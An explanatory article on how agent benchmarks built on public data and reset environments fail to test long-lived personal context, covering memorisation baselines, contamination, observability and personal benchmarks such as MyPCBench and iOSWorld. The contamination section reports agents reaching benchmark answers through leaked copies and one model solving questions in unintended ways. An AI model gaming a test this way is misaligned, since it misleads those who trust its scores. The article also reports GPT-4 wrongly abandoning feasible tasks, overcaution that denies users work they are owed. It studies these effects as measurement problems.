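# Why agent benchmarks built on public data and visible state miss long-lived personal context

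## What do standard agent benchmarks leave out about a person's own data?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a request in steps, using tools or a screen. For example, it can open an airline's site, compare fares and buy a ticket, whereas a chatbot can describe the flights. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an environment for performing them and a rule for scoring the results. Most of the well-known ones run on public web pages, or on software that starts each task in the same prepared condition. People who use an agent at home use it on their own mail, bank account and photographs. This material is their personal context, which consists of the files, messages, records and habits that build up over time on a person's devices and accounts.

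Agents of this kind reached a mass market in autumn 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI opened its rival, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots browse, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. The user forum for OpenClaw, an assistant for personal computers, is the largest community for personalized agents that Jang, Jang and colleagues know of (*MYPCBENCH*, 2026).

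### The parts of a benchmark

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on desktop computers. Each task begins with a configuration file that names a snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Setup code starts the machine, downloads the files the task needs and opens the right programs. The agent then receives an instruction and a screenshot, and replies with a mouse or keyboard action. It receives a new screenshot after each action and continues until it declares that it has finished, gives up or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A script then retrieves the result from the machine, such as a spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Afterwards, restoring the snapshot returns the machine to its starting point so that the next agent meets the same conditions.

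Other benchmarks vary these parts. Five of them come up constantly in work on agents:

- GAIA has 466 questions, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote for an assistant to answer from the open web, sometimes with an attached file such as a spreadsheet. Each has one short correct answer.
- BrowseComp, from 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the live web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) identifies 232 of them that English Wikipedia alone is enough to answer.
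- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, filled them largely with data from real public sites, including about 90,000 products and 127,390 forum posts.
- OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail client. They run on files that its makers prepared task by task.
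- AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated phone. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, generate the names, numbers and dates in each task at random.

Tests are built this way for good reasons. Zhou and colleagues kept live websites out of WebArena because anti-robot checks and changing content would spoil comparisons between agents. Public data is also easy to share, and short fixed answers are easy to mark. But the same choices remove most of what a user's own device would contain. Every AndroidWorld task starts with the phone's clock at 15:34 UTC on Sunday 15 October 2023. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) lists AndroidWorld's setup steps, which include clearing app databases and inserting the entries a task requires. Rawles and colleagues also chose apps that need no login and store their data on the phone, which excludes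 most banks and delivery services.

Jang and colleagues write in the MyPCBench paper that "the cost of that reproducibility is impersonality." Their own benchmark also restores a snapshot before every task, but that snapshot already contains a simulated person's history, so resetting alone doesn't make a benchmark impersonal.

### What a personal device holds

Jang and colleagues gave that simulated person the identity of Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*. His computer holds 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 2,526 chat and workplace messages, 402 food-delivery orders and 10,746 visits to web pages, along with records of his rides, groceries and restaurant bookings. These figures give a sense of scale, though they come from what the researchers thought plausible for one man's computer, not from a survey of real ones.

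Data like this is heterogeneous, meaning it comes in many formats and sits in many apps. Michael's trip to Philadelphia left a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar block, two boarding passes, some browsing history, three emails and several chat messages, and no single app holds all of these records. Real computers hold an even wider mixture. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real people's files, includes documents, images, video and audio.

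Personal data also builds up over years, and later records overrule earlier ones without deleting them. A phone may contain three home addresses, two of them out of date, and a dentist's appointment that a text message has since moved. People who write questions for public benchmarks try to avoid this kind of change. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart of BrowseComp, requires a single answer that stays the same over time and that public web pages support, and it bars questions that depend on private, paid or downloaded sources. Mialon and colleagues fix the answer to one GAIA question by tying it to the butterfat standards that Wikipedia reported in 2020. A question about where someone "usually" eats can't be fixed in the same way, because the answer should change when the person's habits do.

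Personal data is also user-specific, in that much of it has meaning only relative to one person. The message "Same place, 7?" makes sense to the two people who wrote and received it, but is useless to anyone else. "Mum" refers to different women on different phones. A $41 charge at a Thai restaurant might be the user's dinner or a colleague's birthday present. No reference work contains the answer, and a model's training data is unlikely to include it.

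GAIA shows how much easier an agent's job is when these properties are absent. One of its questions comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales, and the agent has to total the food sales, excluding drinks. People do give assistants jobs like this, but here the agent is handed the right file. On a person's own laptop, it might have to choose among `sales_final`, `sales_final2` and a copy attached to an email from the accountant.

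### Reordering Friday's dinner

Consider the request "reorder my usual Friday dinner".

The agent first has to find the old orders. They are probably in a delivery app, but the user may have two of them and may also phone one restaurant directly, leaving only a card payment as a record. Other orders leave several records. In MyPCBench, a food order also posts a charge to the simulated bank and sends a confirmation to the inbox, so an agent that searches everywhere will find the same order three times and must count it once.

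When a collection is too large for a model to read whole, the common technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages from the collection and gives them to the model before it answers. Yang and colleagues warn that fetching only the few best matches is brittle when the clues are scattered over many files or a long stretch of time. In the dinner request, for example, no receipt contains the words "usual Friday dinner". A message about a friend's Friday dinner party contains most of them, and it could easily rank above forty receipts that give the date in digits and never mention the day of the week.

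Suppose the agent collects the receipts anyway. Over the past year there are 40 Friday orders, 26 from a Thai restaurant and 14 from a ramen bar. On a simple count the answer is Thai, but the last nine Fridays were all ramen, which could be a new habit or a phase. The order is also for one bowl some weeks and two bowls other weeks, and only the calendar shows that the user's partner travels every other week. Inferring a habit from many records, none of which states it, is called profiling, and here reasonable people could reach different conclusions.

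Before spending any money, the agent also needs to check whether the bar has closed or dropped the dish from its menu, whether the saved address is the old flat, and whether tonight's calendar already has a dinner in it. If the evidence stays balanced between Thai and ramen, a competent agent would probably ask.

In a standard benchmark, the instruction would instead have been to use the delivery app to order one spicy miso ramen from the ramen bar on Alder Street, send it to a given address and pay with the saved card. AndroidWorld's templates have this form. One is to send a text message with given wording to a given phone number. Another is to create a calendar event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. An agent still has to find the right app and get through its menus, which most agents could not do in 2024. But whoever wrote the instruction has already found the restaurant,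 worked out the dish and done most of the checking.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around one invented iPhone user, includes both kinds of wording. In one task the agent must reserve a table for two at Harborline Seafood at seven tonight. In another it must find the restaurant the user orders from most frequently and reorder from it. Even the second task is easier than the Friday request, because "most frequently" makes it clear that the agent should count orders, and the day of the week doesn't matter.

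The wording of a task changes what a score means. Forlini lists ordering groceries among the everyday tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's test of agents. "Order these twelve items" and "order the usual" would both fit that description, but success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

It also changes how the task is scored. A short script can score the version that names the dish by checking for one row in the orders database. For the personal version, someone must first decide whether Thai or ramen was right. The designers of a simulated user can settle that in advance by planting a clear habit in the records, but a real user's records may not contain one.

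### The claim about existing benchmarks

In the April 2026 HippoCamp paper, Yang and colleagues write that existing benchmarks "largely assume public data and fully observable states" and therefore do not test long-lived personal context or evidence spread over a user's devices. The benchmarks they list just before this include BrowseComp, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and several datasets for tool use and document search, but not WebArena, OSWorld or AndroidWorld. Jang, Jang and colleagues make a related complaint about web, desktop and mobile tests as a group, that agents work on empty desktops and in generic apps with very little in their databases. Extending the HippoCamp claim to WebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld still needs its own evidence.

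The sentence also makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the tests use material that anyone can look up or that their makers invented for the task, and hardly any that belongs to one person's life. The second is about state. An environment's state is everything that is true of it at a given moment, and an observation is the part the agent sees at one step. A state is fully observable when the observation reveals all of it.

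A test could use private data and still show the agent all of it, for instance by pasting a user's whole history into the prompt. Jang, Jang and colleagues report something close to this in earlier personalization tests, including LaMP and LongMemEval, where the model receives its user's context as a ready-made profile or conversation history. A test can also use public data without showing the agent all of it. BrowseComp runs on public data, but no agent sees the whole web at once, and the task is to find the hidden page. Xie and colleagues also define OSWorld's tasks as partially observable. The claim about data could therefore turn out mostly right and the claim about state mostly wrong, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

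Agent benchmarks are built largely, but not entirely, on public data. WebArena (Zhou et al., 2023) gives its shopper a record of more than 35 orders over two years, and one example task is to find out when the user last bought shampoo. That history is thin compared with Michael Scott's, which includes 402 food deliveries alone. WebArena also has a separate user profile on each site, so a purchase in the shop leaves no matching charge or message elsewhere. To choose the sites, the researchers reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories to see what people do online, but they filled the sites with other people's public data.

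Both claims concern construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. One way a test can lack validity is by leaving out part of that ability, as a driving test would if it never took the learner onto a main road. The fully specified ramen order has this fault if someone reads the score as a measure of how well an agent can look after a person's affairs, but not if they read it as a measure of whether the agent can operate a delivery app. Validity therefore depends on the conclusion people draw from a score as well as on the tasks behind it, and an advertiser's wrong conclusion is not a flaw in AndroidWorld.

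A benchmark can also fail because its score reflects something besides the ability it is meant to measure. WebArena's prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4, the strongest model tested, wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%. Tests on personal data can have the same problem. If an agent correctly infers that the user wants ramen but fails to press a small payment button, it gets the same score as if it had ordered the wrong dinner.

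## What does a score on public data fail to show about private data?

Suppose a user asks an agent when the Louvre closes on Wednesdays and when their sister's flight lands tonight. Each question has one short answer, which may be a single line of text somewhere, but the Louvre question is easier for four reasons that have little to do with how well the agent searches.

The model may already know the Louvre's hours from training. If it doesn't, many web pages list them, so an agent that misses one page will probably find another. "The Louvre" means the same thing to everyone, so the agent can type it into a search box as it stands. The search engine will probably rank a good page near the top, because so many people have run the same search and clicked on the page that helped them.

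An agent answering the flight question has none of this help. The booking was not in any model's training data, and the landing time may appear only in one forwarded email. The agent can't usefully search for "my sister" until it has worked out which of the user's contacts she is. Nobody but the user has ever searched that mailbox.

A high score on public questions could therefore depend partly on help that is unavailable on a private device. Researchers have measured the effect of the model's own memory more directly than the effects of the other sources of help.

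### What models know before they search

Parametric knowledge is what a model knows from training. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the same questions again without the search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a search-agent benchmark of the same name, reports this test for six recent models on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and a set of expert academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam. A model got credit for a question if any of its four tries was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Even on BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without search.

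These models could have answered the BrowseComp questions without having seen them before, because a model trained on much of the web can sometimes work out from general knowledge which college held a three-day event in 2002. Counting the best of four tries also produces higher scores than counting a single try.

A second experiment used *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which keeps 830 of the BrowseComp questions but replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 pages. Annotators marked the pages that support each answer, so anyone running the test can remove exactly those pages. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all of them but left the search tool working. Six models that had averaged 26.1% from memory, with no search, now averaged 6.2%, and all six scored lower than before. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

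The paper's explanation is that agents mostly guess an answer and then search for confirmation, and its record of their searches supports this. More than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a page it had retrieved. When agents retrieved a page that supported the answer, they used it less than a third of the time. But the remaining pages included near misses that Chen and colleagues had collected as distractions, and these may have caused part of the fall by misleading the agents. On a personal device, an agent is also often right to drop a guess that the documents don't support. If the user's mail has no trace of the sister's flight, the agent should report that and not offer a plausible time.

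The benchmark itself uses a different method to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test, and they left out events that made world news. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but its table of scores shows a drop of about 14 to 36, depending on the model.

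The order of the models changed too. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp, 68.0% to 51.4%, but DeepSeek led on the recent facts, 37.6% to 33.9%. A model's rank on BrowseComp therefore unreliably predicts how it will do on material that is new to it.

The researchers also gave both sets of questions to people, who solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This suggests that the obscure, recent facts in the new set are no harder to look up. Most of the drop in the models' scores is therefore most likely due to their no longer being able to rely on facts memorized in training. The effect won't last, though, since a model trained next year may know these facts too.

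### Copies, names and clicks

An agent is more likely to find a fact that appears on several pages. If it overlooks any given relevant page 30% of the time, it finds an answer that appears on only one page 70% of the time. If three pages have the answer and the misses are independent, the agent fails only when it overlooks all three, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The real benefit is smaller because misses aren't independent, since one badly worded query can miss all three pages.

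Chen and colleagues counted an average of 2.9 pages containing the answer to each BrowseComp-Plus question. The questions are about hard-to-find facts, and the count covers only the pages the team collected, so an ordinary public fact must appear on many more. Personal data also has copies, but they are often partial. A food order in MyPCBench, for example, leaves a bank charge that gives the restaurant and the price but not the dish.

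BrowseComp-Plus also shows roughly how much accuracy drops when an agent misses pages. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions with BM25, an old and simple method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query. With a newer search model that compares meanings, it answered 35.42%. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting pages, it answered 93.49%. The model was the same each time, so most of its failures came from not finding the pages. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and stronger agents search better, but a single miss matters more for any agent when only one record exists.

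*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on names. It uses more than 6,000 generated, linked documents in two versions with the same facts and sentence structure. One version uses real names, and the other replaces them with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Any difference in a model's score between the two versions shows how much the model gains from familiar names.

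Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and close to zero on the version with invented names. The score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Letting the models search once raised both scores but widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than with no documents. When given ten documents that included the right ones, the models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better. Unfamiliar names seem to make it harder for models to find the right documents, but not to understand them.

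Gu and colleagues also had agents navigate from one page to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached its target about 30 percentage points more often in the real version. It could guess, for example, that a link to the University of Toronto might lead towards another Canadian. In 48% of its steps, its reasoning mentioned something it had not seen on any page. This kind of knowledge would not help an agent guess where a stranger keeps their tax returns.

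Even an unfamiliar proper name like "Caleb Ardent" refers to the same person in every document, whereas "my sister" and "the trip" can refer to different things in different documents. SynthWorlds never requires the agent to turn such a phrase into a name before it can search. Its results therefore cover the difficulty of unfamiliar names, but not the added difficulty of working out what these phrases refer to.

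Search engines also learn from their users. *Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2024) explains that a web search engine can treat a click on a result as a sign that the page is relevant to similar later searches. It can also learn from how people reword failed queries. In a personal collection, the owner is normally the only person who clicks. *Leveraging User Behavior History for Personalized Email Search* (2021) adds that queries may not carry over from one mailbox to another, since they refer to the contents of one person's email.

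The lack of click data may matter less to an agent than to a human searcher. The search tools in BrowseComp-Plus use no clicks, yet GPT-5 answered 70.12% of the benchmark's questions correctly with the better tool. This evidence is indirect because a question stayed in the benchmark only if OpenAI's o3 model or an annotator had already found its supporting pages on the ordinary web. Private data also offers something in place of clicks. *A Frequency-Based Learning-To-Rank Approach for Personal Digital Traces* (2020) proposes ranking personal records by the people, times and places they have in common. For example, an airport pickup in tonight's calendar and a message from the same person this morning would both help the right flight confirmation rank higher.

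### Answers that leak into the test

Benchmark contamination happens when information about the answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability under test. Keeping a test secret prevents models from training on its questions and answers, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that this closes only one of five routes. For instance, if a hospital wrote a secret genetics test from published case reports, a model trained on those reports would have an advantage even though the questions never leaked. An agent can also find an answer during the test by searching the web and landing on a copy of the benchmark.

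*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this last problem occurs on six medical benchmarks. The paper's main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions that many websites have copied. The agent was nearly always right once it had seen a leaked answer.

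The effect on overall scores was much smaller. The researchers put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions where its searches found no suspicious links. But they detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers can explain at most about two points. The rest may come from differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

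Gemini Deep Research also encountered frequent leaks that had little effect on its score. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, it opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search on, but it already scored 97% with search off, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly.

The best documented correction to a BrowseComp score is also small. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways when working as a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

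So far, BrowseComp scores seem to depend less on the answers agents find online than on the knowledge they already have. Testing on a person's unpublished files has the advantage of largely avoiding both problems.

### Checking what the model gets right with no documents

A no-context baseline is the score a model gets on the same questions without documents or a search tool. It shows how much of the model's usual score comes from training or guessing rather than from information it finds.

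Here is an invented example. Two agents answer 100 public questions, first with search and then without.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with search | 70 | 60 |
| Right without search | 50 | 20 |
| Found only by searching | 20 of the other 50 (40%) | 40 of the other 80 (50%) |

Agent A scores ten points higher than Agent B on the usual leaderboard. But Agent A can answer half of the questions without searching, and it does worse than Agent B on the rest. Agent B looks like the better choice for searching a mailbox that neither model has seen.

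Something similar happened with two real models. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that on BrowseComp, with credit for the best of four tries, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. MiniMax's total was higher, at 73.0% to 69.8%, but tools gained it only about 51% of the points it had missed without them, compared with about 62% for DeepSeek. On the recent facts, where memory didn't help either model, DeepSeek led by 38.3% to 28.0%.

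The calculation assumes that an agent keeps every answer it already knew, but the experiment with the removed pages shows that this is not always true. Agent A's remaining questions may also be harder than Agent B's, because a model is likely to know the easy ones already. The two scores must also follow the same rules. MiniMax's 44.5% counts the best of four tries, but its main BrowseComp score of 60.4% is an average over four tries, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

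*EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could answer questions about private emails without seeing them. The emails belonged to employees of Enron, an energy company, and a US regulator published them in 2003 during an investigation. The researchers cleaned up 103,638 of these emails from 150 inboxes and had language models write 528,304 questions about them. Without the emails, Llama 3.1 70B answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Scores on popular public question sets can exceed 60% without the source documents.

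They then tested how good a search tool has to be before it helps. They gave the model the right document in a chosen share of cases and a random one in the rest. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model did better with no document until it received the right one about 85% of the time. A developer could improve a mediocre search tool a good deal on that test and still learn little about whether it was worth having. On the Enron questions, the model always did better with documents than without them.

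Part of this contrast comes from how Ryan and colleagues built the test, because they kept a question only if neither Llama nor a second model, Mixtral, could answer it without the email. The low baseline therefore doesn't show how much of an ordinary mailbox a model could guess. Some personal facts are fairly easy to guess. A student probably has classes on weekdays, and a parent of small children probably doesn't go out much on Tuesday nights. Personal benchmarks therefore also need a baseline measured without the private data, particularly when their answers are common habits.

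### Why private data can be easier

Private data removes some of an agent's help, but it can still be easier to search than the web. Bendersky and colleagues point out that personal collections are typically many orders of magnitude smaller than public ones. The average inbox in EnronQA has about 492 emails after cleaning, or roughly 200,000 words at the average email length. That is about two novels, and an agent could read all of it. It could also count every payment to a restaurant in a bank statement, whereas no one can count every relevant page on the web.

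The size of a collection makes some difference to search. Chen and colleagues expanded theirs to 9.8 million pages, which is about 98 times its original size by their own counts, though their text says 10 times. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with the better search tool but rose slightly with keyword search, from 3.49% to 5.42%.

Reading everything also has problems. When Ryan and colleagues put 100 Enron facts into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 91% of the questions about them. With 1,000 facts, it answered 79%, and it did better when a search tool selected the 100 most relevant facts. This is a small model from 2024, and current models can handle far longer texts. But personal files also include video and audio. Although an agent could list HippoCamp's roughly 2,000 files in a moment, they take up 42.4 GB.

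A personal collection also has dates, senders and folders, and its owner usually knows that the item they want exists. An agent looking for flight details can limit its search to emails from the past two months. Folders are less dependable. Bendersky and colleagues describe a 1996 study of 20 email users by Whittaker and Sidner. People who tidied their mail every few months ended up with more than half of their folders too vague or too narrow to be useful. The owner's memory helps the agent only if the owner includes it in the request, as in "it's in an email Ana forwarded last week".

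Private data can be easy to search when a request is specific. In EnronQA, plain keyword search put the right email among its first five results 87.5% of the time, and GPT-4o answered 81.2% of the questions with that search. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same keyword method, given the full question, found only 1.2% of the supporting pages in its first five results. The public test was far harder to search, despite the advantages of public data.

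Much of this is due to how the questions are worded. BrowseComp's writers deliberately hid the names that would make a search easy. The Enron questions had to single out one email among ten similar ones, so they are full of names and events from that email. "When does my sister's flight land?" and "reorder my usual Friday dinner" contain no such clues.

EnronQA and LiveBrowseComp both have no-context baselines close to zero, yet GPT-4o scored 81.2% on EnronQA, while the best of eleven newer models scored 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp. Private data is therefore not harder in general, and lowering a BrowseComp score by a fixed amount won't predict how an agent will do on someone's laptop.

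### When a private test becomes public

Researchers usually have to publish a personal benchmark for others to use it, and then its data is no longer private. For example, anyone can download EnronQA with its questions and answers. Some material may be public from the start. Michael Scott in MyPCBench is a television character whose job and colleagues any model can already name.

Yang and colleagues tested agents on HippoCamp without web access, which stops them from looking up published answers during a run but does not prevent a model from having trained on them beforehand. A study of memorisation by Ryan and colleagues showed how well such training can work. They trained small add-ons to Llama 3.1 8B on reworded versions of 10,000 Enron questions and their answers. The best add-on then answered 79% of the original questions with no emails to consult.

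A test can also lose its value without anyone training on it deliberately. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents. Gu and colleagues note that by 2025, Llama 3.3 70B scored above 26 out of 100 without them. A no-context baseline measured at a benchmark's release is therefore valid only for the models of that time, and each new model needs its own.

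## Are the states in standard benchmarks fully observable?

In WebArena and OSWorld, the agent sees one page or one screen at a time and has to scroll, search and open things to see more. The second half of Yang and colleagues' claim, that existing benchmarks largely assume "fully observable states", is therefore wrong for both if read literally. A narrower version is right, which concerns how much of a user's life the agent cannot see and whether the request specifies where to look.

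### States, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical description of such an environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explained the idea, which comes from operations research, using a robot that has a map of an office building but can't always tell one corridor junction from another. A POMDP has six parts:

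- S is the set of states the world could be in.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of observations the agent could receive.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

An ordinary Markov decision process has only the first four. It is "fully observable" in the technical sense, meaning that the agent always knows the current state. Remembering the past doesn't help the agent, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the action.

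On a phone, the state includes every message in every app, while the observation may be one screenful of one conversation. An agent that can't see the state can keep a belief, written b, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it works out a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action led to s′, given what the agent believed before. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make what the agent then saw more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

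Suppose an agent is looking for the sister's flight confirmation, which is equally likely to be in the user's work or personal mailbox. The agent searches the personal mailbox, where a search would find the email 80% of the time if it were there, and finds nothing. Searching doesn't move emails, so only O changes the probabilities. The personal mailbox gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the work mailbox 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives 17% and 83%. The agent should search the work mailbox next, but it is too early to tell the user that the email isn't in the personal one.

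Language-model agents don't normally calculate any of this. They keep a record of what they have seen and reason about it in words. They still need that record because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, an agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

*Unified Agent* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse an agent does without memory. In its 200 simulated episodes, a user interacts with one of several devices in a rendered home and later makes a request without naming the device, such as a request to book "the restaurant I've been looking at". GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.198 out of 1 with only the current observation, and 0.613 with the full record of earlier observations as well. A short running summary did slightly better, at 0.668, although the same team designed both the summary and the test. The episodes are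 built so that the important clue is no longer observable when the user makes the request, so the results show how badly an agent without memory does in such cases, but not how common they are.

### What the benchmarks leave out of sight

Xie and colleagues call OSWorld's tasks partially observable in this formal sense. Their agent can receive a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a text list of the elements on the screen, such as buttons and text fields, with their names and positions. Software for blind users relies on the same information.

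WebArena (Zhou et al.) defines states, actions, observations and transitions, and keeps observations separate from states. An observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the active tab's content. The agent chooses its next action using its whole history of actions and observations, which would be unnecessary if the current page revealed the entire state.

In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, the agent and a simulated customer can both use tools, and each receives separate observations. In one set of tasks, the customer has no mobile data, and the agent succeeds only if the fault on the customer's side is fixed. The agent has to learn through conversation what only the customer can see.

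iOSWorld and MyPCBench are also POMDPs by their makers' definitions. The formalism therefore doesn't distinguish personal benchmarks from standard ones.

The difference is in how much the screen leaves out. OSWorld's tasks start from 302 prepared states. In a typical spreadsheet task, the right file is already open, and the agent can't yet see only the rest of that spreadsheet and the contents of the program's menus. In the MyPCBench paper, Jang and colleagues complain about nearly empty apps, which hide just as little, and add that most tasks name the application to open.

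In standard benchmarks, the part of a user's state that the agent can't see is small, created for the task and reset afterwards, and the request usually says where to look. One exception is WebArena's question about shampoo, where the agent has to work out that the answer is in the order history. The claim is defensible only for the user's state, since BrowseComp's answers are hidden across the whole web.

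### Where the agent can get a missing detail

A detail that a task depends on may be in the request itself, or it may be findable, meaning that it is somewhere on the device or in an account the agent can open. Otherwise, either the agent can learn it only by asking the user, or it is absent, meaning that neither searching nor asking will produce it.

The table below sorts the details of three real tasks. Two are from WebArena, and the dinner request is from *iPrefBench*, a benchmark of phone agents (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

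| Task | In the request | Findable | Only from the user | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When was the last time I bought shampoo" | The product | The date, in the order history | | |
| "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop" | The shop's name | | | The number, which the site doesn't give |
| Book dinner tomorrow night, somewhere nice and Japanese this time | The day, the meal and the cuisine | The user's habit of choosing bar seating at such places | A table for three at 7:30 | |

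The right response is different in each case. For the shop's number, the agent should reply that it isn't available. OSWorld has 30 impossible tasks of this sort, where the agent scores only by declaring failure. Agents find it hard to recognise that something is absent without also giving up too easily. WebArena's instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible made GPT-4 abandon many feasible tasks, but it also raised the share of impossible tasks GPT-4 handled correctly from 44.44% to 77.78%.

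These categories depend on the setting as well as the wording. WebArena has no user to ask, so anything that only the user knows is effectively absent there. The number of people coming to dinner would become findable if the agent could read the group chat where they arranged it. An agent on a real phone often can't tell which case it is in, because even after ten failed searches, the record might exist somewhere it hasn't looked.

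Asking also has drawbacks. In a POMDP it is an action like any other, and Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that arrives later because it stops to ask for directions. Suppose a wrong dinner annoys a user as much as ten unnecessary questions would. If the agent is 80% sure that the user wants ramen, the expected annoyance from ordering it without asking is 0.2 × 10, or two questions' worth, so the agent should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected annoyance is half a question's worth, so it should order without asking.

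### iOSWorld: the same phone with more information on each screen

Jang and colleagues built 26 iPhone apps for iOSWorld, modelled on real ones such as WhatsApp, Uber and Venmo. They filled the apps with the records of one fictional user, Jordan Avery, who works in San Francisco and is training for a half marathon. The records include 611 bank transactions, 79 past rides and 40 message conversations. As in MyPCBench, the records are consistent across apps.

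Of the 133 tasks, 27 need only one app and 60 require the agent to carry information between two and eight apps. The other 46 test memory and personalization and require profiling, such as working out Jordan's most common ride. A coding agent drafted the tasks, and people then carried out every one by hand and corrected 44 of the 175 candidates. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, decides whether each run succeeded. It agreed with human graders on 89% of the 128 runs they checked.

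Each model attempted the tasks twice with a limit of 50 steps, once with only screenshots and once with both screenshots and the screen's accessibility tree. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | All tasks, screenshots | All tasks, with tree | Memory tasks, screenshots | Memory tasks, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3 | 51.9 | 8.7 | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6 | 46.6 | 13.0 | 34.8 |
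| GPT-5.4 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 6.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8 | 28.6 | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Opus went from 4 to 25 of the 46 memory tasks, which is far too large a change to be chance. The tree covers only the current screen, so the improvement is not evidence that the agent could see more of Jordan's life. The tree can expose a label that is tiny or just out of view, but the agent still has to open the bank app to learn anything about the bank account, so the state is partially observable in both conditions.

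The tree also helps the agent aim, because it gives the position of every button. With screenshots alone, 10.1% of Opus's taps came just before another tap in nearly the same place, which Jang and colleagues treat as a sign that the first tap had missed. In one task, Opus understood the request equally well with and without the tree. With screenshots alone, it found the right restaurant, added the food and reached the checkout, but spent its remaining steps trying to press a small payment control. With the tree, it finished the task in 22 steps.

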